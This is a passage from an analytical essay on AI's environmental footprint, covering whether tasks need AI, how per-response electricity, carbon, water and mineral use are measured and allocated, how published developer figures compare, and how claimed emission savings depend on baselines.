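That seems right, because the people who run the systems have far more influence than the people who use them. If a company that answers a billion prompts a day saved a tenth of a watt-hour on each, no user would notice, but the company would save 100 megawatt-hours a day. Over a year, that would supply about 3,400 American households, based on Kim and colleagues' figure for household consumption. So the small amount of energy in a prompt may be a good reason for users not to worry, but it doesn't excuse the company. Even for users, the reassurance applies best to typing questions, and someone who leaves several software agents working overnight would need new figures.

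### Does the task need AI at all?

Not building a tool is the surest way to limit its harm. In the Green Software Foundation's *Green AI Position Paper*, the first step of the life cycle is therefore to consider whether a problem needs AI, or whether something that uses fewer resources would achieve the same outcome. The foundation is an industry body, and the paper's committee includes people from Microsoft, Accenture and Siemens.

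Defra, the British environment ministry, gives its teams similar advice. Its *Sustainability* guidance tells them to use a rule, a search or a simple script if that is enough. If they do need AI, it tells them to choose the smallest model that meets the need, store the answers to repeated requests, and let several teams share one run of a model.

Rehak turns the advice into a prohibition on using AI wherever conventional statistics can produce similarly useful results, citing research on predicting how patients fare after a brain injury. For other tasks, he wants small models built for a single job, such as detecting bicycles in images or saving water. His slogan is "small is beautiful". Small models use far less energy and don't concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to run large ones.

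Rehak goes too far when he says that small models and statistics cover virtually all the actual uses of AI. A small model that detects bicycles can't explain an unfamiliar program or help rewrite it, and 84 per cent of software developers in a 2025 survey used AI. He is right about the many tasks that people give to a large model only because it is already there.

Jennings, Deb and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety*, tried to find out how common such tasks are. "Digital sobriety" means using software only when necessary. They count a query as unnecessary if a tool without AI could give comparable help using fewer resources. They took the opening prompts about software from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and drew 200 at random. They then removed repeats, unintelligible prompts and the like, and three reviewers sorted the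 remaining 148 by hand.

| Type of prompt | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid: has a standard answer | How does merge sort work? | 64 | 43.2% |
| Complex: needs reasoning about a context | Which approach should I use? | 61 | 41.2% |
| Convenience: saves some effort | Write a familiar function with new variable names | 23 | 15.5% |

Jennings and colleagues treat the factoids as unnecessary but don't settle whether the conveniences are. Most of the waste came from requests for information, of which 57 out of 75 were factoids. By contrast, most requests for a decision, a recommendation or a summary needed some reasoning.

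The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because the filter kept only prompts containing a sentence that began with a word such as "how", "what", "why" or "explain". This favours factual questions and removes many plain instructions to write or repair a program.

The estimate of the savings is weaker still. Jennings and colleagues conclude that digital sobriety could cut energy use by up to 43 per cent. But they assume that a chatbot query takes 0.3 watt-hours and a web search 0.03, so the searches that replace chatbot queries would still use a tenth of the energy, which lowers the maximum saving to about 39 per cent. The search figure also looks ten times too low. They cite a 2009 blog post in which Google put a search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours. On that figure, switching to a search would save nothing. Searches may well have become more efficient since 2009, but the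 paper gives no evidence of how much.

The pattern is more useful than the percentage, because if simple look-ups make up a large part of what people ask, a provider can automatically send them to a small model, as Jennings and colleagues suggest. Millions of users then wouldn't have to judge each question before typing it.

Even a tool with an admirable purpose raises the question of whether it should be developed or used at all. Only three of the 92 papers that Kudina and colleagues reviewed mentioned choosing not to develop or use an AI system as a possible solution. In one, Richie challenges the assumption that every available medical technology is necessary and that its emissions therefore don't matter. In another, Robbins and van Wynsberghe want developers to ask, before they create any model, whether it is worth an environmental impact that may last for decades. They expect the answer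 to be no in many cases. In the third, Bolte and colleagues question whether people should take AI for granted at all.

The count of three out of 92 may understate how many researchers think this way, because Kudina and colleagues searched a single database in March 2024 and left out whole books, where philosophers do some of their work. Still, the makers of the scan reader can't settle the matter just by saying that it helps patients. The hospital should ask whether the program finds tumours that its radiologists miss, or only marks the ones they would have seen anyway.

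### Why contributing to a goal is different

A developer that has to contribute to a sustainability goal must take on a further job, beyond limiting the harm from the work it already does. Moral philosophers have long drawn a similar line between duties not to harm, which apply to everything a person does, and duties to help, which leave some freedom over when and how. A surgeon who feels obliged to do something about famine can give money instead of helping through surgery. Similarly, a hospital that wants to cut its emissions can replace its boilers, and there is no reason to expect that scan-reading software is the best place to look for savings.

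Many AI tools are useful in ways that no environmental indicator would measure. A translation program lets a patient describe her symptoms to a doctor who doesn't speak her language, and another program describes a street to a blind pedestrian. Requiring either one to serve an environmental goal would distract its makers from the tool's main purpose.

Requiring every tool to have a sustainability goal would also encourage companies to market their tools with weak claims. Falk and van Wynsberghe found that many publications on AI and sustainability are really about economic efficiency and mention lower use of resources as a side effect. The makers of the scan reader could easily do the same, saying that better readings mean fewer repeat scans, less electricity and fewer car journeys to the hospital. All of this could be true, but nobody designed the program to make these savings or measured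 them, and they could be tiny compared with the energy used to heat the building. Heilinger and colleagues warn that people who count marginal improvements as meaningful contributions may come to think they have done enough. Some developers might even add features that increase a tool's footprint just to meet the requirement. For example, a translation app that attached a recycling tip to each answer would use more electricity and probably change nobody's habits.

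A label helps buyers only if some products lack it, so they would learn nothing from one that every AI tool could earn by naming a sustainability goal. The Green Software Foundation avoids this problem by leaving AI for sustainability out of its definition of "Green AI". The committee argues that including it "would blur the scope" and might draw attention away from AI's own impact. Any developer can therefore try to meet the standard, whatever their tool is for. The exclusion also benefits the companies on the committee, which don't have to account for what their customers do with AI.

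### What a narrow label leaves out

A serious objection to this convenience is that if only tools with an environmental purpose need to seek the label, the makers of other tools may feel excused. Kunkel and colleagues complain that researchers already neglect the environmental impact of most existing applications.

According to an industry analysis they cite, AI and other digital technology can lower the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 per cent. Cheaper production can lead people to burn more oil and gas, and countries to take longer to give them up. Another study they cite found that in 2022 the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy. Efficient code and a solar-powered data centre would do little to offset such effects.

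The objection shows that the duty to limit harm has to cover a tool's application effects as well as its footprint, but not that every tool must do environmental good. A model that leads to more oil being burned makes things worse than the baseline, and its makers should answer for that. The scan reader changes little outside the hospital, so its makers have only its footprint to answer for.

The line is harder to draw for a general chatbot, because its developer can't foresee every use. Kunkel and colleagues want AI companies to report the emissions that result from the use of their products. They also recommend that software teams ask how a tool will change people's behaviour over time once many people use it. They have more hope for commitments by a whole sector than for those of single companies, since even a large company has limited influence alone. A duty to contribute to sustainability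 goals would also make more sense at the sector level. A large AI company may well have a duty to work on clean energy or conservation without each of its products having one.

A deeper objection to the argument is that no AI tool has a footprint of zero, so a tool without environmental benefits leaves the environment slightly worse off than no tool would, however careful its makers are. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Real Sustainability?* (2023), Rehak writes that people who apply AI to sustainability must always seek a net benefit. If the same rule applied to all AI, every tool would need to do some environmental good to make up for its footprint.

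But under the same rule, schools and bakeries would be unacceptable too. A society can sustain many activities that do some environmental harm, provided the total stays within what the environment can bear. That requires limits on the total, which can't be set by testing one tool at a time. This is a real weakness of limiting harm tool by tool.

### Which goals count?

So far, "sustainability goal" has mostly meant an environmental goal. But the Sustainable Development Goals also include good health and good education, and by that list the scan reader contributes simply by doing its job. Whether it is unreasonable to require every AI tool to contribute therefore depends on which goals count.

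The duty is too demanding if only Falk and van Wynsberghe's seven environmental problems count, for the reasons already given. If all 17 goals count, it is very easy to meet, because economic growth is one of them and nearly any product that sells can claim to contribute to it. An advertising system or a popular video game would pass.

A compromise would be to count environmental goals and essential needs, such as health, food, clean water and basic education, but not growth. This is closer to the United Nations commission's priorities. The scan reader would pass, but the video game would not. This has some appeal as a rule for who may use the label, but as a duty for every tool, it would forbid developers to make anything merely enjoyable or convenient, a restriction that few people would accept for novels or football. Owe and Baum's view of comfort and convenience is more plausible here.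 On that view, the game's makers would have to limit its electricity use but not justify its purpose as sustainable.

### Authors who would ask a different question

In a 2022 paper, Bolte and colleagues object to starting from individual tools. They criticise what they call an ethics of carefulness, which means accepting AI as inevitable and trying to make each system less harmful. They direct this criticism at a report by two German research and advocacy organisations that lists 13 criteria for sustainable AI. They argue that such a list provides no way to weigh one criterion against another, and that assessing systems one at a time misses what happens when AI is everywhere.

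They propose an ethics of desirability instead, which starts by asking whether a use of AI is wanted, who wants it, and whom it harms. They illustrate it with the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's example of a house that faces the sun. That one design decision provides shelter, warmth and light, so the builder doesn't have to add energy efficiency later at extra cost. They think sustainability should guide AI development in the same way from the start. This approach would also give a voice to people whom developers seldom hear, such as those who live near the waste.

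Bolte and colleagues even doubt that the phrase "sustainable AI system" makes sense. They understand sustainability as the capacity of a complex system, such as a forest or a town, to keep its organisation and structure. On this view, a program deserves praise for helping to maintain something worth maintaining, not merely for keeping itself going. This standard is stricter than limiting harm, because every tool would need a positive reason to exist, but looser than requiring an environmental goal, because keeping a health service running could be reason enough. Whether a tool meets it is a good question, but a hospital that has to choose software this month would have no procedure for answering it. Somebody must decide which systems deserve to last, and Bolte and colleagues admit that they have no settled way of doing so.

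Schütze objects on political grounds in *The Problem of Sustainable AI* (2024). He argues that the search for sustainable AI comes from an economic system that treats every problem as technical, and that the search protects this system from change. He borrows a comparison from Elizabeth Kolbert's book *Under a White Sky*. Asian carp were brought to the United States in the 1970s to control algae in fish ponds, then escaped and spread. They could threaten the Great Lakes only because engineers had altered the flow of the Chicago River to suit industry. The river now has an electric barrier to keep the fish out. Schütze thinks using AI to monitor damaged forests is the same kind of repair, and suggests that nobody would need to monitor them if they had been healthy all along.

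Schütze's comparison proves less than he wants. He reports that the barrier has worked so far, and once the river has been altered, an electric barrier may be much better than none. Similarly, a damaged forest may need monitoring even though it should never have been damaged. He also concedes that AI may provide good solutions for water, energy and transport, but thinks the exploited labour, lost privacy and environmental damage outweigh the benefits. That could be true of only some tools, and he doesn't assess any particular one. His verdict is less useful than his questions about why anyone is planning a given system, who benefits from it, and whether a social or political measure would work better.

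Rehak makes a related point about city traffic. Before a model can optimise traffic, somebody has to decide whether to favour cars, bicycles or pedestrians, and whether to aim for short journeys, clean air or healthy citizens. These aims can conflict, and a city cannot leave the choice between them to a model. A company that sells "sustainable" traffic control may therefore have made a political choice for its customers without telling them.

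He applies the same reasoning to large language models. Because they consume so much, he thinks anyone who still wants to deploy one needs an extremely good reason, and more profit for a few people isn't one. No single person can decide whether the benefits justify the consumption, so he wants the public to negotiate it, preferably without the AI industry taking part. Excluding the companies would guard against their interests influencing the decision, but they hold many of the electricity and water figures the public would need to make it.

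## How is an AI tool's own footprint measured?

Before a hospital or a city can judge whether a tool is worth what it consumes, somebody has to find out how much that is. No meter shows it. A chatbot's response occupies part of a computer for a few seconds, and that computer shares its cooling, its building and its trained model with millions of other responses. Measuring a footprint therefore means adding up some direct costs and dividing up many shared ones. For greenhouse gases, the sum for one response is:

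**emissions per response = (E × PUE × I) + T/N + H/M**

- E is the electricity that the computers use to produce the response.
- PUE, short for power usage effectiveness, accounts for cooling and other overhead in the data centre.
- I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.
- T is the emissions from training the model, and N is the number of responses it gives before its developer retires it.
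- H is the embodied emissions of the hardware, and M is the number of responses the hardware handles in its working life.

Specialists usually give the result in grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), a unit that expresses methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

### Choosing a unit

The same formula works for a finished task or a year of service, and the choice of unit can change which tool looks better. A model that solves a problem in one long response may use less electricity overall than a model that needs five short ones, even though it uses more per response.

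The gap is largest for coding agents, programs that write and test software by sending a model one request after another. Simon Couch estimates that a day's work with such agents uses as much electricity as about 4,400 typical chatbot queries (cited in Willison, 2026), so a per-query figure is of little use to someone who works this way.

The BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify paid for *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), a study by the Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy. According to the Carbon Trust's *New report explores path to better understand and manage AI video emissions*, generating a video takes at least a hundred times as much energy as answering a simple text query. For one model on the American grid, a 5.4-second clip causes about 50 to 100 grams of CO2e, including training and hardware, roughly the footprint of a cup of coffee from a pod. The result depends heavily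 on the model and the video settings.

The makers of a streaming series generated more than 2,000 clips to get one short scene. If each clip caused the same emissions as a cup of coffee, the scene would account for 100 to 200 kilograms. For a production company, the finished scene is a better unit of measurement than the clip, because the company would otherwise have filmed that scene conventionally. The consultants saw signs that AI might sometimes use less energy than traditional production, but their data were too uncertain to confirm this. They want the industry to agree on product category rules, a common method for assessing one type of product.

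### Drawing the boundary

The boundary is the list of activities that count towards the footprint. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of boundary affects the measured footprint. The researchers, who work at Google, measured the electricity used to answer text prompts to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025.

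| Component | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **0.24** |

They then repeated the calculation as many earlier studies had done it, counting only the AI chips and only the most efficient tenth of data centres. The result was 0.10 Wh, less than half the first figure for the same service.

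Even the wider boundary leaves out the internet connection, the user's phone or laptop, data storage and training. Elsworth and colleagues exclude outside networks and users' devices because Google doesn't control them. That rule makes sense when a company is deciding what to improve, but it's a poor way to measure what a tool consumes, since a phone uses electricity no matter who controls it. Google does control training, so the rule doesn't explain why they leave that to future work.

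For now, devices and networks probably matter less than data centres. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, identifies data centres as the largest source of the technology's environmental impact. The regulator is less sure about the future, because people may replace working phones and computers with new ones that can run AI.

### Measuring or estimating the electricity

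An operator can measure electricity directly. Google's engineers recorded the power drawn by each machine that served Gemini, multiplied it by the time the machine was assigned to the job, and divided the total by the number of prompts. They measured for at least a day so that a few half-finished prompts made no difference.

Outsiders can make similar measurements only on open models, which anyone can download and run. They often use CodeCarbon, the program that Falk and van Wynsberghe recommend to developers. These tests can overstate a commercial service's energy use per prompt, because a test computer handles one prompt at a time while a commercial service shares the energy among many prompts processed together. In 2022, researchers measured 4 Wh per prompt for BLOOM, an open language model, without processing prompts together. According to Elsworth and colleagues, two methods of testing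 the same version of Meta's Llama model gave results that differed by a factor of six.

Without access to a model, researchers have to calculate. Epoch AI, a research group, started from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Producing one token, about three quarters of a word, takes roughly two arithmetical operations for every parameter in use. The group assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters at a time and that a typical response had 500 tokens:

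- 2 × 100 billion = 200 billion operations per token
- 200 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations per response

Suppose a chip, together with its share of the server, draws 1,000 watts and performs 100 trillion useful operations a second. The response then takes one second and uses about 0.28 Wh. Epoch AI's result was about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the 3 Wh that Alex de Vries calculated in 2023 for an older model. That tenfold gap matches the error Ritchie allowed for when she looked into chatbots. But the new figure also depends on assumptions. If the chip performed half as many useful operations a second at the same power, the estimate would double.

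A later paper by Microsoft researchers in *Joule*, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, reports almost the same number, a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in large-scale service. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Mytton explains in *Energy use of AI inference* that the median comes from three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. He thinks many public estimates are too high because they ignore batching and similar savings, but warns that long reasoning and agents can quickly change these figures.

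A model's size alone is an imperfect guide to its electricity use. The French developer Mistral AI found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. But tests by a French government laboratory for Arcep found that some models of very different sizes used the same amount of energy, and that some low-energy models gave answers as relevant as those of large models.

### From electricity to carbon

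Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add a fifth to the electricity used for computing. Google's data centres average 1.09, while Arcep found an average of 1.42 in the French data centres it surveyed for 2024. Anyone who uses a published energy figure should check whether it already includes this overhead. Google's 0.24 Wh figure does, so multiplying it by PUE would count it twice.

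Carbon intensity differs far more between places. In 2024 the average kilowatt-hour of electricity caused 581 grams of CO2e in Poland, 352 in Ireland and 80 in Finland, against a world average of 445.

Take an invented chatbot that uses 0.3 Wh per response, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour:

- 0.3 Wh × 1.2 = 0.36 Wh, or 0.00036 kWh
- 0.00036 kWh × 400 g = 0.144 g

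The same response causes 0.0072 grams of emissions on a very clean grid, at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 0.295 grams on one that runs mostly on coal, at 820 grams. Making the software twice as efficient would save much less than moving it from the coal grid to the clean one.

### Sharing out training and hardware

Suppose that training the chatbot's model caused 10,000 tonnes of emissions. If the model gives a trillion responses before it is retired, training adds 0.01 grams to each. If it gives only 100 billion, training adds 0.1 grams.

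| Grid, g per kWh | Electricity for the response | With training over a trillion responses | With training over 100 billion responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.007 g | 0.017 g | 0.107 g |
| 400 | 0.144 g | 0.154 g | 0.244 g |
| 820 | 0.295 g | 0.305 g | 0.395 g |

Training accounts for more than 90 per cent of the footprint in the top right-hand case, but about 3 per cent in the bottom row, with a trillion responses. People who argue over whether training or use matters more may have different models and grids in mind.

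The total number of responses a model will give is a forecast until the developer withdraws it, so a company can make the training emissions per response look small with an optimistic forecast. A company could avoid that suspicion by publishing its total training emissions and the number of responses so far. Dividing training emissions across uses also matters more for specialised tools. If training the hospital scan reader caused 2 tonnes of emissions and it read 200,000 scans in its lifetime, training would add 10 grams to each scan.

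Whether to include training in the footprint depends on the decision being made. When a user is deciding whether to ask one more question, training has already happened, so only the extra electricity counts. A ministry choosing a chatbot for all its staff needs to include a share of training, because its purchase helps fund the developer's next model. A label needs to include it too, because it describes the whole product. Arcep adds that developers also train models they never release and retrain the ones they do, and those emissions have to be allocated as well.

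Published totals for training emissions depend on the electricity grid and on which emissions are counted. In the estimates that Arcep collected, training OpenAI's GPT-3 used three times as much electricity as training BLOOM, a model of about the same size, but caused 18 times the emissions, 552 tonnes against 30. BLOOM's developers used France's low-carbon grid. For a much larger Llama model in 2024, Meta reported about 9,000 tonnes, counting only the electricity used by the AI chips. The French consultancy Carbone 4 estimated 19,600 tonnes for the complete life cycle. Estimates from 2019 still circulate but are now mainly of historical interest. The best-known one in Arcep's list, 284 tonnes, covered an automated search through many designs for a language model. Training a similar model without the search caused less than a tenth of a tonne.

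The emissions from making hardware, like those from training, are spread over the responses it helps produce. Researchers who took apart an Nvidia A100 card, which carries a common AI chip, estimated that making one causes 150 kilograms of CO2e. If the card handles a response every two seconds for four years, it produces about 63 million responses, and its manufacture adds 0.002 grams to each. The rest of the server and the building add more, and a card that stands idle half the time adds twice as much per response. According to a study by the French environment agency that Arcep cites, use accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of AI chips' life-cycle carbon. Manufacture would account for a larger share on a very clean grid, because the electricity would cause so little carbon.

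### Two carbon figures for the same electricity

Companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the data centre's local grid. A market-based figure reflects the company's electricity contracts, so a firm that buys wind power may count that electricity as nearly carbon-free even if the local grid relies heavily on gas.

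The location-based and market-based methods can give very different results. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's purchased energy caused 15.1 million tonnes of CO2e by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. In North America, its contracts reduced the figure from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million. In Asia and the Pacific, they reduced it only from 2.2 million to 1.9 million.

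Alphabet also reports that it procured 100 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources. It calculates this percentage globally over a full year, so solar power bought in one country at noon can balance coal power used in another at midnight.

The choice of method also affects the figure for a single prompt. Elsworth and colleagues used a market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 grams for the electricity. Adding 0.010 grams for hardware and some smaller direct emissions gives the 0.03 grams that Google published. With the location-based factor they also report, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt causes about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

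Market-based accounting rewards companies that pay for clean power, and a long contract may make it possible to build a new wind farm. But a company can also buy certificates from a fifty-year-old dam, which does not change what power is generated. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* says the current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. Two customers may also claim the same clean power, a risk that Alphabet acknowledges outside Europe.

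The purchase matters only if it led to clean power that would not otherwise have existed, and neither figure shows whether it did. Companies should publish both, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used accounting standard, recommends. The location-based figure is safer for comparing two tools because it depends on where the computers run, not on the certificates the company buys.

Neither method covers hardware manufacturing. Alphabet reported 9.0 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 for a category made up almost entirely of capital goods, such as servers and new buildings. That is three times its market-based figure for energy. Accounting rules assign these emissions to the year of purchase, so they look especially large while a company is expanding.

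### Water, minerals and land

A carbon figure can't replace measures of other environmental damage, partly because reducing one kind of damage may increase another. Data centres can save electricity by evaporating water to cool their machines. If a company reported only carbon, evaporative cooling in a drought-stricken region would make its tool look more sustainable.

For water, the counterpart of PUE is water usage effectiveness, the litres a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Google's average is 1.15 litres. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied this by the electricity used for a median prompt, excluding the data centre's overhead, to get 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. They counted water that evaporates but not water that the data centre returns.

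They also left out the water that power stations and chip factories use. Arcep cites an estimate that training GPT-3 took 700,000 litres of water to cool the data centres. Including the water used to generate electricity raised the estimate to 3.5 million litres, five times as much.

Even an accurate total for water use is a poor measure of the harm, because a litre matters more in a dry place. In the dry summer of 2022, a Dutch newspaper revealed that a Microsoft data centre had used 84 million litres of water in a year, when the company had predicted 12 to 20 million. People living near a data centre need the figure for that site, since an average over all the company's data centres could hide high water use there.

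For minerals, life-cycle analysts weight each material by how scarce it is and how fast people are extracting it. They express the total as an equivalent amount of antimony, a scarce metal. On the scale Mistral AI used, a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, while a kilogram of copper counts as less than a milligram. The measure covers only depletion, not poisoned rivers near mines or miners' working conditions, which Heilinger and colleagues would assess separately.

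Land use is the least studied part of an AI tool's footprint. Data centres cluster near cables, power lines and customers, where space is often already short, and Amsterdam and Singapore have paused new ones partly for that reason. Land use could be measured in square metres per response, but this would not be very useful because a square metre of wetland would count the same as a square metre of old car park.

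### Comparing what developers have published

In the summer of 2025, three developers published figures for a typical use. The second column comes from Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a life-cycle study that Carbone 4 carried out with the French environment agency.

| | Google, Gemini | Mistral AI, Le Chat | OpenAI, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Response of 400 tokens | "Average" query |
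| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not given | 0.34 Wh |
| CO2e | 0.03 g, market-based | 1.14 g, location-based | Not given |
| Water | 0.26 mL, cooling only | 45 mL, life cycle | 0.3 mL |
| Minerals | Not given | 0.16 mg of antimony equivalent | Not given |
| Making the hardware | In the carbon figure | Yes | Not stated |
| Training | No | Separate total | Not stated |

The reported emissions figure for Mistral's assistant is more than thirty times Google's, or about twelve times if Google's location-based figure is used. Some of the remaining gap may come from Mistral's wider boundary, the length of the response or a dirtier grid, and some may be a real difference in efficiency. Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes. Elsworth and colleagues nevertheless call their water figure orders of magnitude lower than Mistral's, although they counted only cooling water.

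Google's unit is also based on a median. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by their average electricity use per prompt and picked the model that handled the middle prompt. They did this because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of electricity. The median is a fair way to describe what a typical user does, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total electricity use, because the heaviest prompts contribute most to that total.

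Mistral's separate total for its model Large 2 is 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent. The company describes this as the footprint of training, but also as the footprint "after 18 months of usage". Arcep takes the carbon figure to cover training alone, while ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* takes it to include use. The model came out in July 2024 and the figures run to January 2025, so neither reading fits well with 18 months of use. Anyone who adds a share of this total to the 1.14 grams may therefore be counting some emissions twice.

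OpenAI's numbers come from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who didn't say what they cover or how they were calculated. They look plausible beside the other estimates, but without those details they can't be reliably compared.

All these figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the electricity used for a median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of changes to the models. Google was still using the May 2025 figure in 2026, but noted that it could change with new models and habits and that nobody had independently verified it.

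### Estimating closed models

Most people use closed models, which outsiders can't run on their own computers. The Carbon Trust cites an analysis in which 84 per cent of AI use went to models with no environmental disclosure and only 2 per cent to models whose developers had disclosed figures directly. Cloud providers' carbon dashboards don't help much, because they combine the emissions from all of a customer's computing.

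In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, whose members include the researcher Sasha Luccioni, released a method called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) to fill this gap. The group measured the energy use of more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs, varying the chips, the batching and the way the model was spread across machines. It then matched closed models to these results and projected their energy use as a range instead of a single number. It also adjusted the estimates to fit the few figures that developers have disclosed.

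For the same task, energy use could vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. The most capable versions used nearly four times as much energy as the light, fast ones. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much. Price was a rough guide to energy use, but in about one in five comparisons the cheaper model had the higher estimate.

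The group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This finding and Google's 33-fold improvement can both be true, because Elsworth and colleagues measured the energy use of the median prompt in one service. That figure falls when the company sends more prompts to small models, and they name smaller models as one reason for the improvement. The newest large models may use as much energy as their predecessors.

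CLEER is much better than a guess, and the group designed it so that a developer's own measurements can replace its estimates. But it can't serve as a check on developers, because it relies partly on their data. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, which outsiders have no accessible way to measure, so the group based its Gemini estimates on the energy figure Google published for those chips. Any error in that figure would carry over into CLEER's Gemini estimates.

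### From one response to every data centre

OpenAI reported in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, they would use about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That would be less than a thousandth of the roughly 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025, an International Energy Agency figure reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026).

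The other 99.9 per cent includes AI training, video and agents, but also much that is unrelated to AI, such as email, films and bank records. The agency expects the total to reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

A United Nations study found that only ten countries used more electricity in 2025 than the world's data centres did (Wright, 2026, *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint*). Coal supplies about 30 per cent of the data centres' electricity, renewables 27, gas 26 and nuclear 15, according to the agency's figures in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026).

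Efficiency gains have not stopped total footprints from growing so far. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025, although its data centres became more efficient. A company can truthfully advertise a falling footprint per prompt while its total footprint rises, so a buyer needs both numbers.

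On 23 June 2026, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked major AI companies to disclose the total carbon, water and land footprints of their systems and to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Participation in his initiative is voluntary and it adds no new rules, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI's Environmental Footprint* (2026). The launch announcement did not name any company that had joined.

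The announcement also did not specify a common unit or boundary, although one of the aims is to let people compare companies. One company could report a market-based figure for its median prompt, while another reported a location-based figure for the whole life cycle. The second company would look worse because its reporting was more thorough.

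## How are the environmental effects of using an AI tool measured?

A company can meter the electricity its model uses, but it can only estimate the emissions an AI tool avoids. Any claim that a tool avoided 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the tool.

### From a trial to a headline figure

Take an invented program that controls the heating in office buildings. In a trial, one building's heating caused 200 tonnes of emissions in the year before the program arrived and 160 tonnes in the year after. The vendor has sold the program to the owners of 1,000 similar buildings, so it multiplies 40 tonnes by 1,000 and announces a saving of 40,000 tonnes a year. An assessor would take the same figures through four steps:

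1. Emissions in the trial building fell by 40 tonnes. This is the observed change.
2. The winter was mild, and emissions from similar buildings without the program fell from 200 tonnes to 180. The baseline is therefore 180 tonnes, and 20 tonnes of the change remain.
3. The owner also replaced the windows, which by the engineers' calculation saved 10 tonnes. The program can take credit for the other 10.
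4. Only 600 of the 1,000 buildings have a control system that the program can operate, and half of their managers soon switch it off. Ten tonnes in each of 300 buildings makes 3,000 tonnes.

The claim is now less than a tenth of what the vendor announced, although the vendor reported every measurement correctly.

The baseline is usually the hardest part to establish. The vendor could have avoided much of this difficulty by randomly choosing which buildings got the program first and comparing them with the buildings still waiting. This method works for heating, delivery routes and crop spraying, where there are many similar cases and the results come within a year. When a model helps chemists find a better battery material, however, nobody can rerun the search without it, so the assessor has to guess how long the chemists would have taken on their own.

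Scaling up results from trials goes wrong mainly because the participants aren't typical. Building owners who volunteer for a trial tend to have modern equipment and an interested manager, and much the same is true of farmers who test a new sprayer.

### One tool, several baselines

The estimated benefit of an AI tool can depend heavily on the baseline. An example is Google's Solar API, which uses computer vision to estimate how much power solar panels on a roof would produce. Google's 2025 environmental report said the service would "help enable partners" to cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes caused by running it. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi found from the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes was the estimated saving from the solar installations themselves, with no estimate of how much of it was due to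 the mapping service.

The service deserves credit for the full amount only if none of those panels would exist without it. Other assumptions lead to very different results. The figures in the lower two rows are invented.

| Without the service, installers would have... | Emissions avoided by the service |
|---|---|
| fitted none of these panels | 6,000,000 tonnes |
| fitted 95 per cent of them | 300,000 tonnes |
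| fitted all of them, but driven to 100,000 more roofs to measure them, at 5 kg of CO2 a trip | 500 tonnes |

The top row is hard to believe because installers were measuring roofs long before this software existed. In the bottom row, the service has saved less than it emitted. That row may understate the savings, because a quick online estimate could persuade some homeowners who would never have called an installer. Google could narrow the range by comparing towns that got the service early with similar towns that got it late.

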